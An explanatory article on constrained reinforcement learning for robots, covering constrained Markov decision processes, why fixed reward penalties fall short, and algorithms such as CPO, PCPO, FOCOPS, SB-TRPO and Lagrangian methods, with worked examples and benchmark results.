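# Safe reinforcement learning with constraints imposed during training: methods, robot demonstrations and fixed task specifications

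## What is reinforcement learning under constraints, and why not simply penalise unsafe behaviour?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training a computer program, called an agent, to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings (for a walking robot, joint angles, body speed and perhaps the distance to the nearest obstacle), takes an action, such as a set of motor commands, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well the step went. The designer writes the formula for the reward. The agent starts without information about which actions are rewarded, so it tries many and shifts towards those that led to higher rewards. Training produces a policy, written π, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The policy is now usually a neural network. It can be deterministic, giving the same action whenever the same state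 comes up, or it can assign each action a probability and draw one at random.

The reward of a single step is a poor guide, since a robot may have to spend energy now in order to arrive somewhere later. The agent therefore maximises its return, the total reward over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish). Later rewards usually count for less: the designer multiplies a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. At γ = 0.995 a reward 100 steps away keeps about 61 per cent of its value. Chance affects both the surroundings and the policy, so the quantity to maximise is an expected value:

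J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The standard mathematical model here is the Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, a reward, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action.

J(π) does not include safety, so a robot that saves time by clipping a doorway can score well. Learning by trial and error is also risky. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test tasks, describes a factory arm that flails at random at the start of training and could hit people working nearby. The simplest remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever something unsafe happens. Reinforcement learning under constraints instead measures harm separately from the reward and sets a limit on it.

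The model for this is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It adds a cost, a second number that the agent collects at each step, and a limit d. Write J_C(π) for the expected total cost of a policy, computed just as the return is. The problem is then to

maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A task may have several costs, such as one for collisions and one for excess joint torque, each with its own limit. A policy that meets every limit is feasible. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999). Its publisher, Routledge, describes a controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput, and one of the book's worked cases is a single-server queue; robots were not its first concern. For finite problems with known probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Achiam, Held and colleagues pointed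 out in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that this was of little help with a neural network steering a robot, and they proposed an algorithm for that case.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, call a policy "tempting" if it earns a higher return than the best feasible policy. If a task has no tempting policies, ordinary reward maximisation already gives the right answer and the constraint makes no difference. J_C is an average, so a policy can meet its limit and still have some bad episodes. Researchers also use other forms of constraint, such as a limit on the probability of harm.

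The formula does not specify when the limit has to hold. Xu and colleagues distinguish two requirements. In "safe deployment", only the final policy must be feasible, and the agent may break the limit any number of times during training. In "safe exploration", every policy produced during training (π₁, π₂ and so on) must be feasible too. The second requirement is much harder to meet, and an agent whose learning curve ends below the limit can meet the first while failing the second badly. Safe deployment may be enough if all training takes place in a simulator, where a crash harms nobody, but it is clearly not enough for a physical robot learning on a factory floor.

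### Two routes

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a building by one of two routes. The fast route has a reward of 10 and an expected cost of 0.2, which could mean one collision in every five trips. The slow route has a reward of 6 and an expected cost of 0. The designer limits the expected cost to 0.05.

Let p be the probability that the robot takes the fast route. Its expected return is 6 + 4p and its expected cost is 0.2p, so the limit allows p up to one quarter. The best feasible policy takes the fast route a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 7. Always taking the fast route would raise the expected return to 10, but its expected cost would be four times the limit, which makes it a tempting policy in the sense of Xu and colleagues.

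If we replace the limit with a penalty of w for each unit of cost, the robot maximises 6 + (4 − 0.2w)p. This is a straight line in p. It slopes upwards when w is below 20, so the robot always takes the fast route, and downwards when w is above 20, so it always takes the slow one.

| Policy | Return | Expected cost | Score at w = 10 | Score at w = 20 | Score at w = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
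| Fast a quarter of the time | 7 | 0.05 | 6.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Always fast | 10 | 0.2 | 8 | 6 | 4 |

At a weight of exactly 20, every policy scores 6, so the best feasible policy ties with the one that always takes the fast route. No fixed weight makes the policy the designer wanted score higher than all the others.

Subtracting a weighted cost from the reward produces an ordinary Markov decision process, and any such process with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy among its best ones. So if every deterministic policy either breaks the constraints or does worse than a randomised policy that satisfies them, a weighted sum cannot single out the best policy. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes this argument with a two-state example. The agent starts in the left state with probability β, and the best policy is to stay there with probability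 (2β − 1)/β, which is two thirds when β = 3/4. The best policy therefore depends on the starting conditions, whereas an ordinary process has one policy that is best from every starting state.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, give an example closer to a real job. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and otherwise as much time as possible at a junction between them. From the junction it has to enter one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the junction. If it tosses a coin to choose between its two available moves, it spends exactly a third of its time in each place, which is optimal. If it always leaves the junction in the same direction, it never visits the other region. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that no fixed combination of the three rewards reliably produces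 the coin-tossing policy.

This probably matters less in practice than the two-route example suggests. The robot in that example has only two pure behaviours, and the limit falls in the wide gap between their costs. A robot that can vary its speed or its distance from obstacles has many behaviours with similar costs, and some penalty weight may well bring it near the limit. Randomising between behaviours also has a drawback. The blog post concedes that randomised policies are hard to defend where people ask for accountability and reproducible behaviour. After a collision, somebody would have to explain that the robot chose the risky route at random. If the designer forbids randomising in the two-route problem, the robot takes the slow route for a return of 6, which any penalty weight above 20 would also have achieved.

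### Finding the weight

A practical difficulty remains, which Achiam and colleagues encountered in 2017. In one of their tasks, Ant-Circle, a simulated four-legged robot earns reward for running fast around a circle of radius 10 and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends outside a strip extending 3 units to either side of the centre. The robot can't run the full circle without leaving the strip, so the best feasible path follows the strip's edges and cuts across between them. The limit on expected total cost was 10. For comparison, they also added the cost to the reward as a penalty with a fixed weight of 1, 5 or 50 and trained with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

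With a weight of 1, the ant maximised reward but incurred what the paper calls "massive constraint costs". With a weight of 5, it minimised costs but never learned to earn any reward. The paper's own algorithm, which recalculates the weight at every update, brought the ant's costs close to the limit while it still earned reward.

The experiment shows that the result is highly sensitive to the weight, but not that every fixed weight fails. Achiam and colleagues tried nothing between 1 and 5, and a value in that range might have done well. The failure at 5 also looks different in kind from the two-route example. An ant that hardly moves from the middle of the strip incurs no penalty, and if the penalty discourages movement before the ant has learned to run, it may never discover that running earns reward. This explanation is a guess from the reported behaviour, but if it is right, a weight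 can suit the finished policy but still prevent training from reaching it.

In *Position*, a paper on deep learning in general, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) tested how hard it is to find a suitable penalty weight. They trained a classifier under the requirement that its average predicted probability for one class be at least 70 per cent, and tried 20 penalty weights across six orders of magnitude. None produced an average of 70 per cent. The 14 smallest left it between about 50 and 54 per cent, and the six largest pushed it to 75 or more. When they let the weight adjust itself during training, 15 of 20 settings for the speed of adjustment hit the target, with 84 per cent accuracy against 74 for the nearest fixed weight. They acknowledge that a finer sweep would probably have found a good weight between 1 and 2.15, but each extra weight requires a full training run. In a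 second task, where half of a network's parameters had to be zero, a methodical search needed seven runs, while the constrained method can do it in one. Neither task involves a robot, so the exact figures are a poor guide to Ant-Circle, but the pattern is the same.

### The case for keeping safety separate

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, drew two arguments from this experience. The first is that a designer cannot calculate the right penalty weight from the desired level of safety, or check a proposed weight before running the algorithm. A penalty that is too small leads to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too severe may prevent the agent from learning anything. A constraint lets the designer specify the desired result directly. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and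 pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and trips pay well enough, reckless driving may be profitable. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

Their second argument is that a penalty weight cannot express a requirement that the agent stay safe while it learns, because even a weight that leads to a safe final policy does not ensure that earlier policies are safe. This is true, but it supports constraints less directly than the first argument, since writing the problem as a CMDP does not make training safe either. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the framework defines which policies are feasible without providing a way to stay among them. That depends on the algorithm. The constrained formulation does supply a standard for judging every intermediate policy, and Ray and colleagues propose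 judging training runs by their average cost per step over the whole run.

They add that there is usually a point at which a system is safe enough, and reducing the cost further brings no useful gain. A limit on the cost marks that point, whereas a weighted penalty keeps trading reward against risk at a fixed rate, however small the risk becomes. They also conjecture that costs transfer between tasks better than rewards do, since a cost for striking a person applies whatever the robot is building.

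Ramirez and colleagues add that constraints make it easier for other people to notice when an engineer trades safety for performance. Lowering a penalty weight to get better performance looks like routine tuning, and the loss of safety may never appear in a report. If the engineer instead raises a limit from 0.05 to 0.1, anyone who reads the specification can see the change and object.

### When a penalty works as well

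Several mathematical results favour penalties, and they are easy to misread as a refutation of everything above. The most important depends on a change in what the penalty applies to. Go back to the two routes, and charge the robot only for the part of its expected cost that exceeds the limit. Its score becomes

6 + 4p − κ · max(0, 0.2p − 0.05).

There is no penalty up to p = 1/4, where the score reaches 7. Beyond that point, the score gains 4 and loses 0.2κ per unit increase in p. The best choice is therefore p = 1/4 for any κ above 20, so the designer no longer has to find a precise value of κ. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a general proof that the penalised and constrained problems have the same optimal solutions once the penalty factor is large enough.

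Whether a penalty keeps the robot within the limit depends partly on the penalty's form. If the excess is squared before being multiplied by κ, the robot in the example settles on an expected cost of 0.05 + 10/κ (for κ above about 67). At κ = 1000 this is 0.06, still over the limit, and the gap closes only as κ grows without bound. An appendix to *CSPO* (2026), a paper on constrained training algorithms, states the general rule that smooth penalties typically need an infinite weight to match the constrained problem exactly, and only certain penalties with a kink can match it at a finite weight, under extra conditions. Large weights also amplify the noise in the estimates that drive learning and can make the agent overcautious.

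This is hardly an argument against constraints. To apply such a penalty, the algorithm has to estimate the policy's average cost and compare it with d, so the limit is still part of the problem. A fixed deduction for each collision involves no such comparison. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on constraint violations from their criticism and count them among the proper methods of constrained optimisation.

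A fixed penalty is enough when the designer will tolerate no failures. In the two-route problem with d = 0, the agent should always take the slow route, and any penalty weight above 20 makes that the optimal choice. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) makes this precise for longer tasks by treating each unsafe state as a trap in which the agent receives −C at every step forever. An agent that stays safe earns at least r_min/(1 − γ), where r_min is the smallest possible reward per step. If C is large enough that an agent entering the trap always earns less than this, whatever rewards it collects on the way, an optimal policy always takes safe actions. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) studies the same question for general control problems. The known result is that a large enough penalty works, and *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) extends it to agents that also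 get a bonus for varying their actions. For those agents, a finite penalty guarantees safety only up to a tolerance, which the designer can make as small as desired.

These proofs assume that a safe policy exists, and they describe the optimum but not how training reaches it. A legged robot on rough ground may be unable to avoid every fall, and a huge penalty for falling could well teach it to stand still.

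As Ramirez and colleagues accept, moderate tuning is good enough for many jobs. They would keep penalties for preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, and use constraints for non-negotiable requirements. Even where a penalty would be adequate, a limit can be more convenient to set because it is in physical units. *ECO* (2026), a study of humanoid walking, found an explicit limit on energy use easier to tune than the scale of an energy term in the reward.

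## How does constrained policy optimisation keep each update within the limits?

To keep every policy feasible during training, an algorithm has to choose each new policy before running it, using only data from the current one. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues proposed in 2017, uses those data to estimate the return and cost of similar policies. It then moves to the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is within the limit. Most of the theory behind CPO concerns how far to trust these estimates.

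### Estimating the cost of an untried policy

CPO starts from an exact formula that Sham Kakade and John Langford published in 2002. The formula uses the advantage A(s, a), which measures how much the expected return improves if the agent takes action a in state s and only then goes back to its current policy, compared with following that policy straight away. For a current policy π and a new policy π′,

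J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · E[A(s, a)], with states and actions both from π′.

The formula gives the difference in total reward between the new policy and the old one. At each step taken under the new policy, the advantage A is how much better its action is than the old policy's usual choice. The difference in total reward is the average of these advantages, with earlier steps counting for more, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. The same formula holds for cost, with a cost advantage A_C in place of A. If γ = 0.99 and the new policy's actions add 0.01 to the expected future cost on average, its total cost is 0.01 × 100 = 1 higher than the old policy's.

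The difficulty lies in the states. The formula needs the states that the new policy would visit, and the agent has seen only those that the old policy visits. Actions are less of a problem, since the algorithm can reweight each recorded action by the ratio of its probabilities under the two policies. CPO therefore combines the new policy's actions with the old policy's states. Similar policies visit similar states, so the error should be small, and Achiam and colleagues proved how large it can get:

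J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a) + 2γε/(1 − γ) · D_TV(s)], with states from π and actions from π′.

The A_C term is the estimate, and the rest is a margin for error. D_TV(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies' action probabilities in state s, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if the policies never choose the same action. The number ε is the largest absolute value of the new policy's expected cost advantage in any state. The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because errors accumulate. One changed action leads the robot to a different state and then to other unfamiliar states, and the cost in each of them counts towards the total.

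An algorithm could add this margin to every cost estimate and subtract a matching margin from every estimate of the return. If it started from a feasible policy, no update would break a limit or lower the return. But when γ is close to 1, the margin is so large that the algorithm would hardly change the policy. Achiam and colleagues therefore left the margin out and limited the size of each step instead.

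### The trust-region problem

At each update CPO tries to solve the following problem, where π_k is the current policy and the averages again use its states:

maximise E[A(s, a)]
subject to J_C(π_k) + 1/(1 − γ) · E[A_C(s, a)] ≤ d
and D_KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ.

The top line sets the objective, which is to find the policy whose actions improve the return most. The middle line requires the current policy's measured cost plus the estimated change to stay within the limit. The last line defines the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one for the estimates to be usable. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, averaged over the states visited. Achiam and colleagues set δ, the limit on this average, to 0.01. For a single motor command that the policy draws from a bell curve of fixed width,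 this lets the centre of the curve move by about a seventh of a standard deviation. Removing the middle line gives the problem solved by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), an earlier algorithm for training without constraints.

Since the margin for error has gone, the new policy may exceed the limit. The paper bounds the excess:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, √(2δ) is about 0.14 and (1 − γ)² is 0.0001, so the possible excess is about 1,400. But if the cost per step is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot be more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100, even for a robot that does something unsafe at every step, so the bound does not rule out any policy. With γ = 0.995, the value in the paper's experiments, the possible excess rises to about 5,600 and the maximum total to 200.

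The value ε = 1 is only an illustration, but with γ = 0.99 and a limit of 10, ε would have to be below about 0.064 for the bound to exclude any policy at all. Smaller steps tend to reduce ε, because a policy that has barely changed has a small advantage over its predecessor. But the trust region limits only the average change across states, while ε depends on the worst state. The policy can change a great deal in a state that the robot rarely visits, so ε can still be large.

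The abstract of the 2017 paper says that CPO has "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration". At normal settings, these guarantees give no meaningful numerical bound on constraint violations. The theory still explains why a small step makes the estimates accurate and which quantities to estimate, but whether CPO stays within a limit in practice depends on how good its approximations are.

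The factor 1/(1 − γ)² is also a problem for robots that run without a natural end, where the aim is to limit the average cost per step over a long time. Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) point out in *ACPO* that CPO's bound becomes useless as γ approaches 1, and that discounting can favour policies that are safe only in the short term. They derived a replacement bound whose factor depends on how quickly the effect of the robot's starting state fades. Their proof assumes that the robot can eventually get from any state to any other, which excludes irreparable damage. The factor is also a maximum over all policies, which would be hard to calculate for a real robot.

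### Computing the step

A neural network policy has thousands of parameters, and solving the trust-region problem exactly would take too long. CPO uses a simpler problem that is nearly the same for small steps. Let Δ be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the return (how fast the estimated return rises as each parameter changes), b the gradient of the cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the amount by which the current policy exceeds the limit, which is negative if the policy is feasible. The problem becomes

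maximise gᵀΔ subject to c + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

Return and cost are now linear functions of the step. The divergence needs a quadratic approximation because its value and slope are both zero at the current policy. The matrix H in this approximation describes how sensitive the action probabilities are to each combination of parameters. The trust region is an ellipsoid around the current policy, and the cost limit is a plane that cuts through it.

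Problems of this kind have a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value whose unknowns are the multipliers. With one cost there are just two: λ for the trust region and ν for the cost limit. The best step is

Δ = (1/λ) · H⁻¹(g − νb), with ν = max(0, (r + λc)/s),

where r = gᵀH⁻¹b measures how much chasing reward raises the cost, and s = bᵀH⁻¹b measures how strongly the cost responds to the parameters. The step follows the reward gradient minus ν times the cost gradient, so ν does the job of a penalty weight. If the reward step would stay within the limit anyway, ν is zero. Otherwise, ν takes exactly the value that brings the estimated cost to the limit. CPO works ν out afresh at every update, whereas a multiplier method carries its value over from one update to the next and adjusts it gradually.

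Suppose a robot's policy has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂. Each unit increase in θ₁ makes the robot cut corners more, which adds 3 to the return and 1 to the cost. Each unit increase in θ₂ lengthens its stride, which adds 4 to the return and nothing to the cost. The trust region is a circle of radius 1.

| Current cost | Step (θ₁, θ₂) | Change in return | Change in cost | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 below the limit | (0.60, 0.80) | +5.00 | +0.60 | 0 |
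| 0.2 below the limit | (0.20, 0.98) | +4.52 | +0.20 | 2.18 |
| 0.5 above the limit | (−0.50, 0.87) | +1.96 | −0.50 | 5.31 |
| 1.2 above the limit | (−1.00, 0) | −3.00 | −1.00 | no solution |

In the third row the policy has broken the limit, but CPO can return to it within one step and still improve the return through the stride. In the last row no step of length 1 lowers the cost by 1.2. The plane misses the circle altogether, and CPO switches to a recovery step, which ignores reward and spends the whole trust region on reducing cost:

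Δ = −√(2δ/s) · H⁻¹b.

Two further techniques make CPO practical. The policy for the four-legged "ant" in the 2017 experiments has about 4,500 parameters, so H would contain about 20 million numbers. CPO approximates H⁻¹g and H⁻¹b without inverting H, using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of H with a vector. CPO also runs a backtracking line search. If the proposed step violates the original constraints on estimated cost and divergence, the algorithm shortens it and tries again. This check detects errors from the straight-line approximation but not errors in the data, because it uses the same recorded episodes used to compute the step.

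The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more mathematically structured than PPO-Lagrangian, a common multiplier method, but more complex to implement.

### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two simulated tasks, each with one cost. In Circle, they trained a point mass and a simple humanoid as well as the ant. In Gather, a point mass or an ant earns a reward of 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. The point mass had two apples and eight bombs around it and a limit of 0.1 on expected cost, while the ant had eight of each and a limit of 0.2. Each update used 50,000 or 100,000 steps of experience. For the ant this was about 200 full-length episodes, enough to estimate the cost fairly precisely. The paper reports averages over 5 training runs for the point mass and 10 for the other agents.

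The experiments mainly compared CPO with primal-dual optimisation, a multiplier method that had the same trust region and line search. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit in every task and held it there. Primal-dual optimisation usually finished within the limit but often overshot or overcorrected on the way. In Ant-Circle, its cost looked acceptable until about update 350, when the ant learned to run. The cost then jumped because the multiplier could not rise fast enough. In the point-mass tasks, starting the multiplier at 1,000 instead of 0 prevented violations but could severely reduce the return. CPO controlled the cost better without lowering the return.

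Part of this success came from cost shaping. In every task except Point-Gather, the algorithms constrained a larger cost, which was the true cost plus the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within 5 steps for the point mass and 20 for the other agents. A small neural network learned to predict this probability during training. Shaping provides a margin of safety, since a policy that keeps the larger cost at the limit has a true cost somewhat below it. The larger cost can also rise before the robot enters an unsafe state, whereas the true cost stays at zero until then. The learning curves in the main comparison show the larger cost. When Achiam and colleagues measured the true cost separately, CPO without shaping slightly exceeded the limit, and shaping removed nearly all of the excess.

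CPO's safety depends heavily on how well it estimates costs. In the appendix, Achiam and colleagues report that for the ant and the humanoid they had to change a setting that controls how far ahead the cost-advantage estimates look. With the setting at its maximum, CPO greatly overestimated the cost gradient and took unsafe steps.

CPO probably did much better than its worst-case bound because it measures the cost again at every update. An error in one step shows up in the next measurement of c, and the next step corrects it, whereas the bound covers the largest error a single step could make. This correction works as long as the measurements are good and the policy never gets too far from the limit. CPO later did badly on OpenAI's Safety Gym tasks, and its successors mostly changed how it recovers from violations or approximates the step.

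### Projecting back onto the limit

In *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization*, Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2020) criticised the recovery step because it ignores reward, which can slow learning. Their algorithm, PCPO, first takes a full TRPO step towards higher return, ignoring the cost, and then moves to the nearest policy whose estimated cost is within the limit. As long as the cost gradient is not zero, such a policy exists however far the current one is over the limit, so PCPO needs no separate recovery mode.

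For the robot that is 1.2 above its limit, PCPO first moves to (0.60, 0.80) and then projects this point to (−1.20, 0.80). This single update brings the estimated cost back to the limit and reduces the return by only 0.4, compared with 3 for CPO's recovery step. However, the combined step has length 1.44, well outside the trust region, where the estimates are less reliable. Correspondingly, PCPO has the same worst-case bound as CPO for a feasible starting policy, but the bound gets looser the further an infeasible starting policy exceeds the limit. For the robot that is 0.2 below its limit, PCPO gains 3.8 in return, compared with 4.52 for CPO, because the projection leaves part of the trust region unused.

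Yang and colleagues compared the two algorithms on Circle, Gather and two simulated traffic problems, with five runs each. In one traffic problem, the agent controlled traffic lights, and no light was to stay red for more than 7 seconds at a time. In the other, it steered a group of self-driving vehicles through a bottleneck without holding human drivers at low speed for more than 10 seconds. Averaged over the tasks, PCPO had 3.5 times less constraint violation than existing methods and about 15 per cent more reward. For the same improvement in reward, it had 66 times less violation than CPO in the point-mass version of Circle and 15 times less in that of Gather. Yang and colleagues used a much smaller trust region than Achiam and colleagues, with δ = 0.0001. With that value, the worst-case excess in the earlier example (γ = 0.99, ε = 1) is about 140, which is still more than the largest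 possible cost.

### Doing without the matrix

Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, found PCPO's results less convincing and noted that it did not consistently beat CPO. They also traced CPO's errors to three sources: a finite sample of episodes, the straight-line and quadratic approximations, and the approximate inversion of H. Their algorithm, FOCOPS, avoids the last two by solving the trust-region problem for the action probabilities themselves instead of for the network's parameters. In that form the problem has an almost explicit solution:

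π*(a|s) ∝ π_k(a|s) · exp[(A(s, a) − νA_C(s, a))/λ].

The ideal new policy starts from the old probability of each action, raises it if the action is good for the return and lowers it if the action has a high cost. The multiplier ν sets how much cost matters, and a smaller λ makes the changes larger. A network of fixed size usually can't match this ideal policy exactly, so FOCOPS trains the real policy to imitate it by gradient descent, skipping states where the policy has already changed too much. The method is called "first order" because it needs only first derivatives, not the matrix H.

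The ideal policy satisfies CPO's worst-case bound, but the network that imitates it does so only approximately. The practical version also gives up CPO's most distinctive feature, the exact calculation of λ and ν at each update, because it would take too much computation. Zhang and colleagues instead keep λ constant and raise ν a little whenever the measured cost is over the limit. In that respect, FOCOPS is closer to the multiplier methods than to CPO.

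Zhang and colleagues tested FOCOPS on six simulated robots, with ten runs each and limits based on half the speed that an unconstrained agent reached. FOCOPS had a higher average return than CPO on all six, from about 10 per cent higher for a running "half-cheetah" to more than double for a two-legged walker (2,486 against 1,040). CPO kept its average cost under the limit on every robot, while FOCOPS exceeded it by about 3 per cent for a swimming robot and by a fraction of a per cent for the half-cheetah. On tasks like these, where cost rises smoothly with speed, FOCOPS therefore achieves a large gain in return with a small loss in safety. On the ant's version of Circle, with a limit of 50, both methods had an average cost of about 50, but FOCOPS earned a return of 966 and CPO 391.

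These algorithms can exceed their limits, particularly on navigation tasks with obstacles. *CSPO* compared them in 2026 with five runs per task and a cost limit of 25. CPO finished well inside the limit with a running ant (19.6) and a humanoid (18.3). It finished over the limit with a hopping robot (28.1) and on three of the four navigation tasks, where its cost was between 26.9 and 33.3. FOCOPS had costs of about 31 on two tasks that require a robot to reach a goal past hazards. PCPO had lower costs than CPO with the ant and the humanoid, but also much lower rewards (1,729 against 3,056 with the ant). The comparison comes from the developers of a rival algorithm, so it may not show the older methods at their best, but it casts doubt on whether any of them reliably improves on CPO.

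### Aiming at zero cost

A limit of 25 permits some unsafe events in every episode. The designer of a robot that works next to people may want none, which means setting d = 0. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) show that CPO can get stuck when d = 0 and trace the problem to the recovery step.

In their example, action *a* leads from the starting state to a second state, where *a* may incur a cost and another action, *b*, is safe. The best policy goes to the second state and chooses *b*, for a cost of zero and a return of γ. An agent that begins by trying every action will sometimes choose *a* in the second state. It can reduce its expected cost by choosing *a* less often there or by going there less often. CPO's recovery step is based only on cost, so it never makes a visit to the second state more likely. The trust region prevents any probability from falling to zero, so the cost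 never reaches zero and recovery never ends. If the first policy goes to the second state half the time, CPO's return can never exceed half of the best return.

SB-TRPO (safety-biased trust region policy optimisation) requires each update to achieve only a fraction β, usually 0.75, of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region. The rest of the step can go towards increasing reward. At β = 1 the rule reduces to CPO with a cost limit of zero. For problems with finitely many states and actions, Wagner and colleagues prove that the exact rule with β below 1 converges to the lowest possible cost and to the best return available at that cost. The proof assumes exact knowledge of return and cost and does not cover the version they ran.

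That version calculates two TRPO steps, one purely for return and one purely for reducing cost, and takes the weighted average that just achieves the required cost reduction. In the two-parameter robot example, with a cost of 1.2 and a limit of zero, the exact rule lowers the cost by 0.75 and raises the return by 0.4. The weighted average lowers the cost by the same amount, but the return falls by 1.75 because the averaged step is much shorter than the trust region allows. The return still falls less than under CPO's recovery step, which reduces it by 3. Wagner and colleagues chose the average because the exact solution is numerically fragile for large networks.

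The experiments compared SB-TRPO with ten other algorithms on seven tasks from Safety Gymnasium, the maintained successor to Safety Gym, with five runs of 20 million steps each. All the other algorithms had a cost limit of zero. The table gives the proportion of episodes without a violation, followed by the "safe return", which is the average return when every episode with a violation counts as zero.

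| Task | SB-TRPO | CPO | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 99%, 7.5 | 99%, 0.96 | 96%, 8.1 |
| Point Push | 79%, 0.33 | 77%, −1.2 | 66%, −0.2 |
| Car Push | 71%, 0.38 | 93%, −1.3 | 72%, 0.05 |
| Point Goal | 68%, 1.6 | 86%, −1.3 | 34%, 2.2 |
| Car Goal | 66%, 1.4 | 82%, −0.73 | 27%, 1.6 |
| Hopper Velocity | 100%, 860 | 100%, 880 | 100%, 970 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 98%, 48 | 99%, −3.8 | 88%, 15 |

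CPO is often the safest of the three, but mainly because it does so little. Its returns are negative on five tasks, and in videos its car moved back and forth near the centre of the circle or stayed away from the obstacle area. The directions of its updates fit this account. On Car Circle they were mostly at right angles to the reward gradient or pointed away from it, as one would expect if CPO spent most of its time in recovery. SB-TRPO's updates were mostly at 60 to 70 degrees to it. FOCOPS earned more than SB-TRPO on the two Goal tasks but had violations in about two thirds or more of its episodes.

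Raising CPO's limit to 15 increased its safe return on Car Circle to 8.3, but reduced the proportion of episodes without a violation from 99 to 54 per cent. In Swimmer Velocity, almost every episode had a violation.

SB-TRPO is therefore the best compromise of the three on most of these tasks, but about a third of its episodes on the Goal tasks still included a violation. The balance between return and safety also depends on the implementation. The results in the table come from a version that estimates advantages directly from complete episodes. A version with learned estimates and the same β had a safe return of 5.9 on Car Goal instead of 1.4, but only 40 per cent of its episodes were free of violations. Raising β to 0.8 brought it most of the way back to the original balance. A designer can adjust this trade-off by changing β, but has to run the training to find out how safe the result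 is.

SB-TRPO also differs from CPO in aiming for safe deployment rather than safe exploration. Wagner and colleagues assume that training takes place in a simulator or another controlled setting. They attribute the remaining violations partly to noisy estimates and partly to sparse costs. In the navigation tasks, a robot that narrowly misses a hazard incurs no cost, just like one that stays well clear. CPO's cost shaping addressed this problem in 2017 by adding a penalty for predicted danger. Wagner and colleagues do not add such a penalty, and they recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that operate during deployment.

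## How do multiplier and barrier methods enforce limits, and why do they oscillate?

Unlike CPO, multiplier methods carry over the weight on cost from one update to the next, raising it when the measured cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. They work with almost any reinforcement learning algorithm, but the weight tends to react late because it depends on past costs. Barrier and penalty methods instead set the weight from the current cost, which removes the delay but makes training easier to destabilize near the limit.

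### From a limit to a price

Multiplier methods start from the Lagrangian, a formula that combines return and cost:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Imagine a game in which one player chooses a policy to make L as large as possible, and an opponent who has seen the policy then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can raise λ without end and drive L towards minus infinity. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than make the second term zero, which leaves J(π). The first player should therefore pick the feasible policy with the highest return, so the constrained problem is the same as

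max over π of [min over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)].

A multiplier method plays the game in the opposite order, with λ chosen first. For a fixed λ, the best policy is the one that maximises the total of r − λc, the reward minus λ times the cost at each step. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The multiplier step then has to make L smaller. Since L changes with λ at the rate −(J_C − d), the algorithm moves λ the other way:

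λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)).

The step size η sets how strongly λ reacts. The maximum keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for causing harm. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes λ as a "learned price of constraint violation".

### PPO-Lagrangian

Ray and colleagues combined these two steps with TRPO and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler relative of TRPO. PPO has no explicit trust region. It compares the new and old probabilities of each recorded action through their ratio ρ, and maximises the average of

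min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A),

where "clip" cuts ρ off at the two bounds. Suppose ε = 0.2 and the new policy makes an action 50 per cent more likely, so that ρ = 1.5. If the action has an advantage of 1, the formula counts only 1.2, and raising the probability by more than 20 per cent brings no further gain. If the advantage is −1, the formula counts the full −1.5. PPO thus ignores gains from large changes in the policy but counts the losses.

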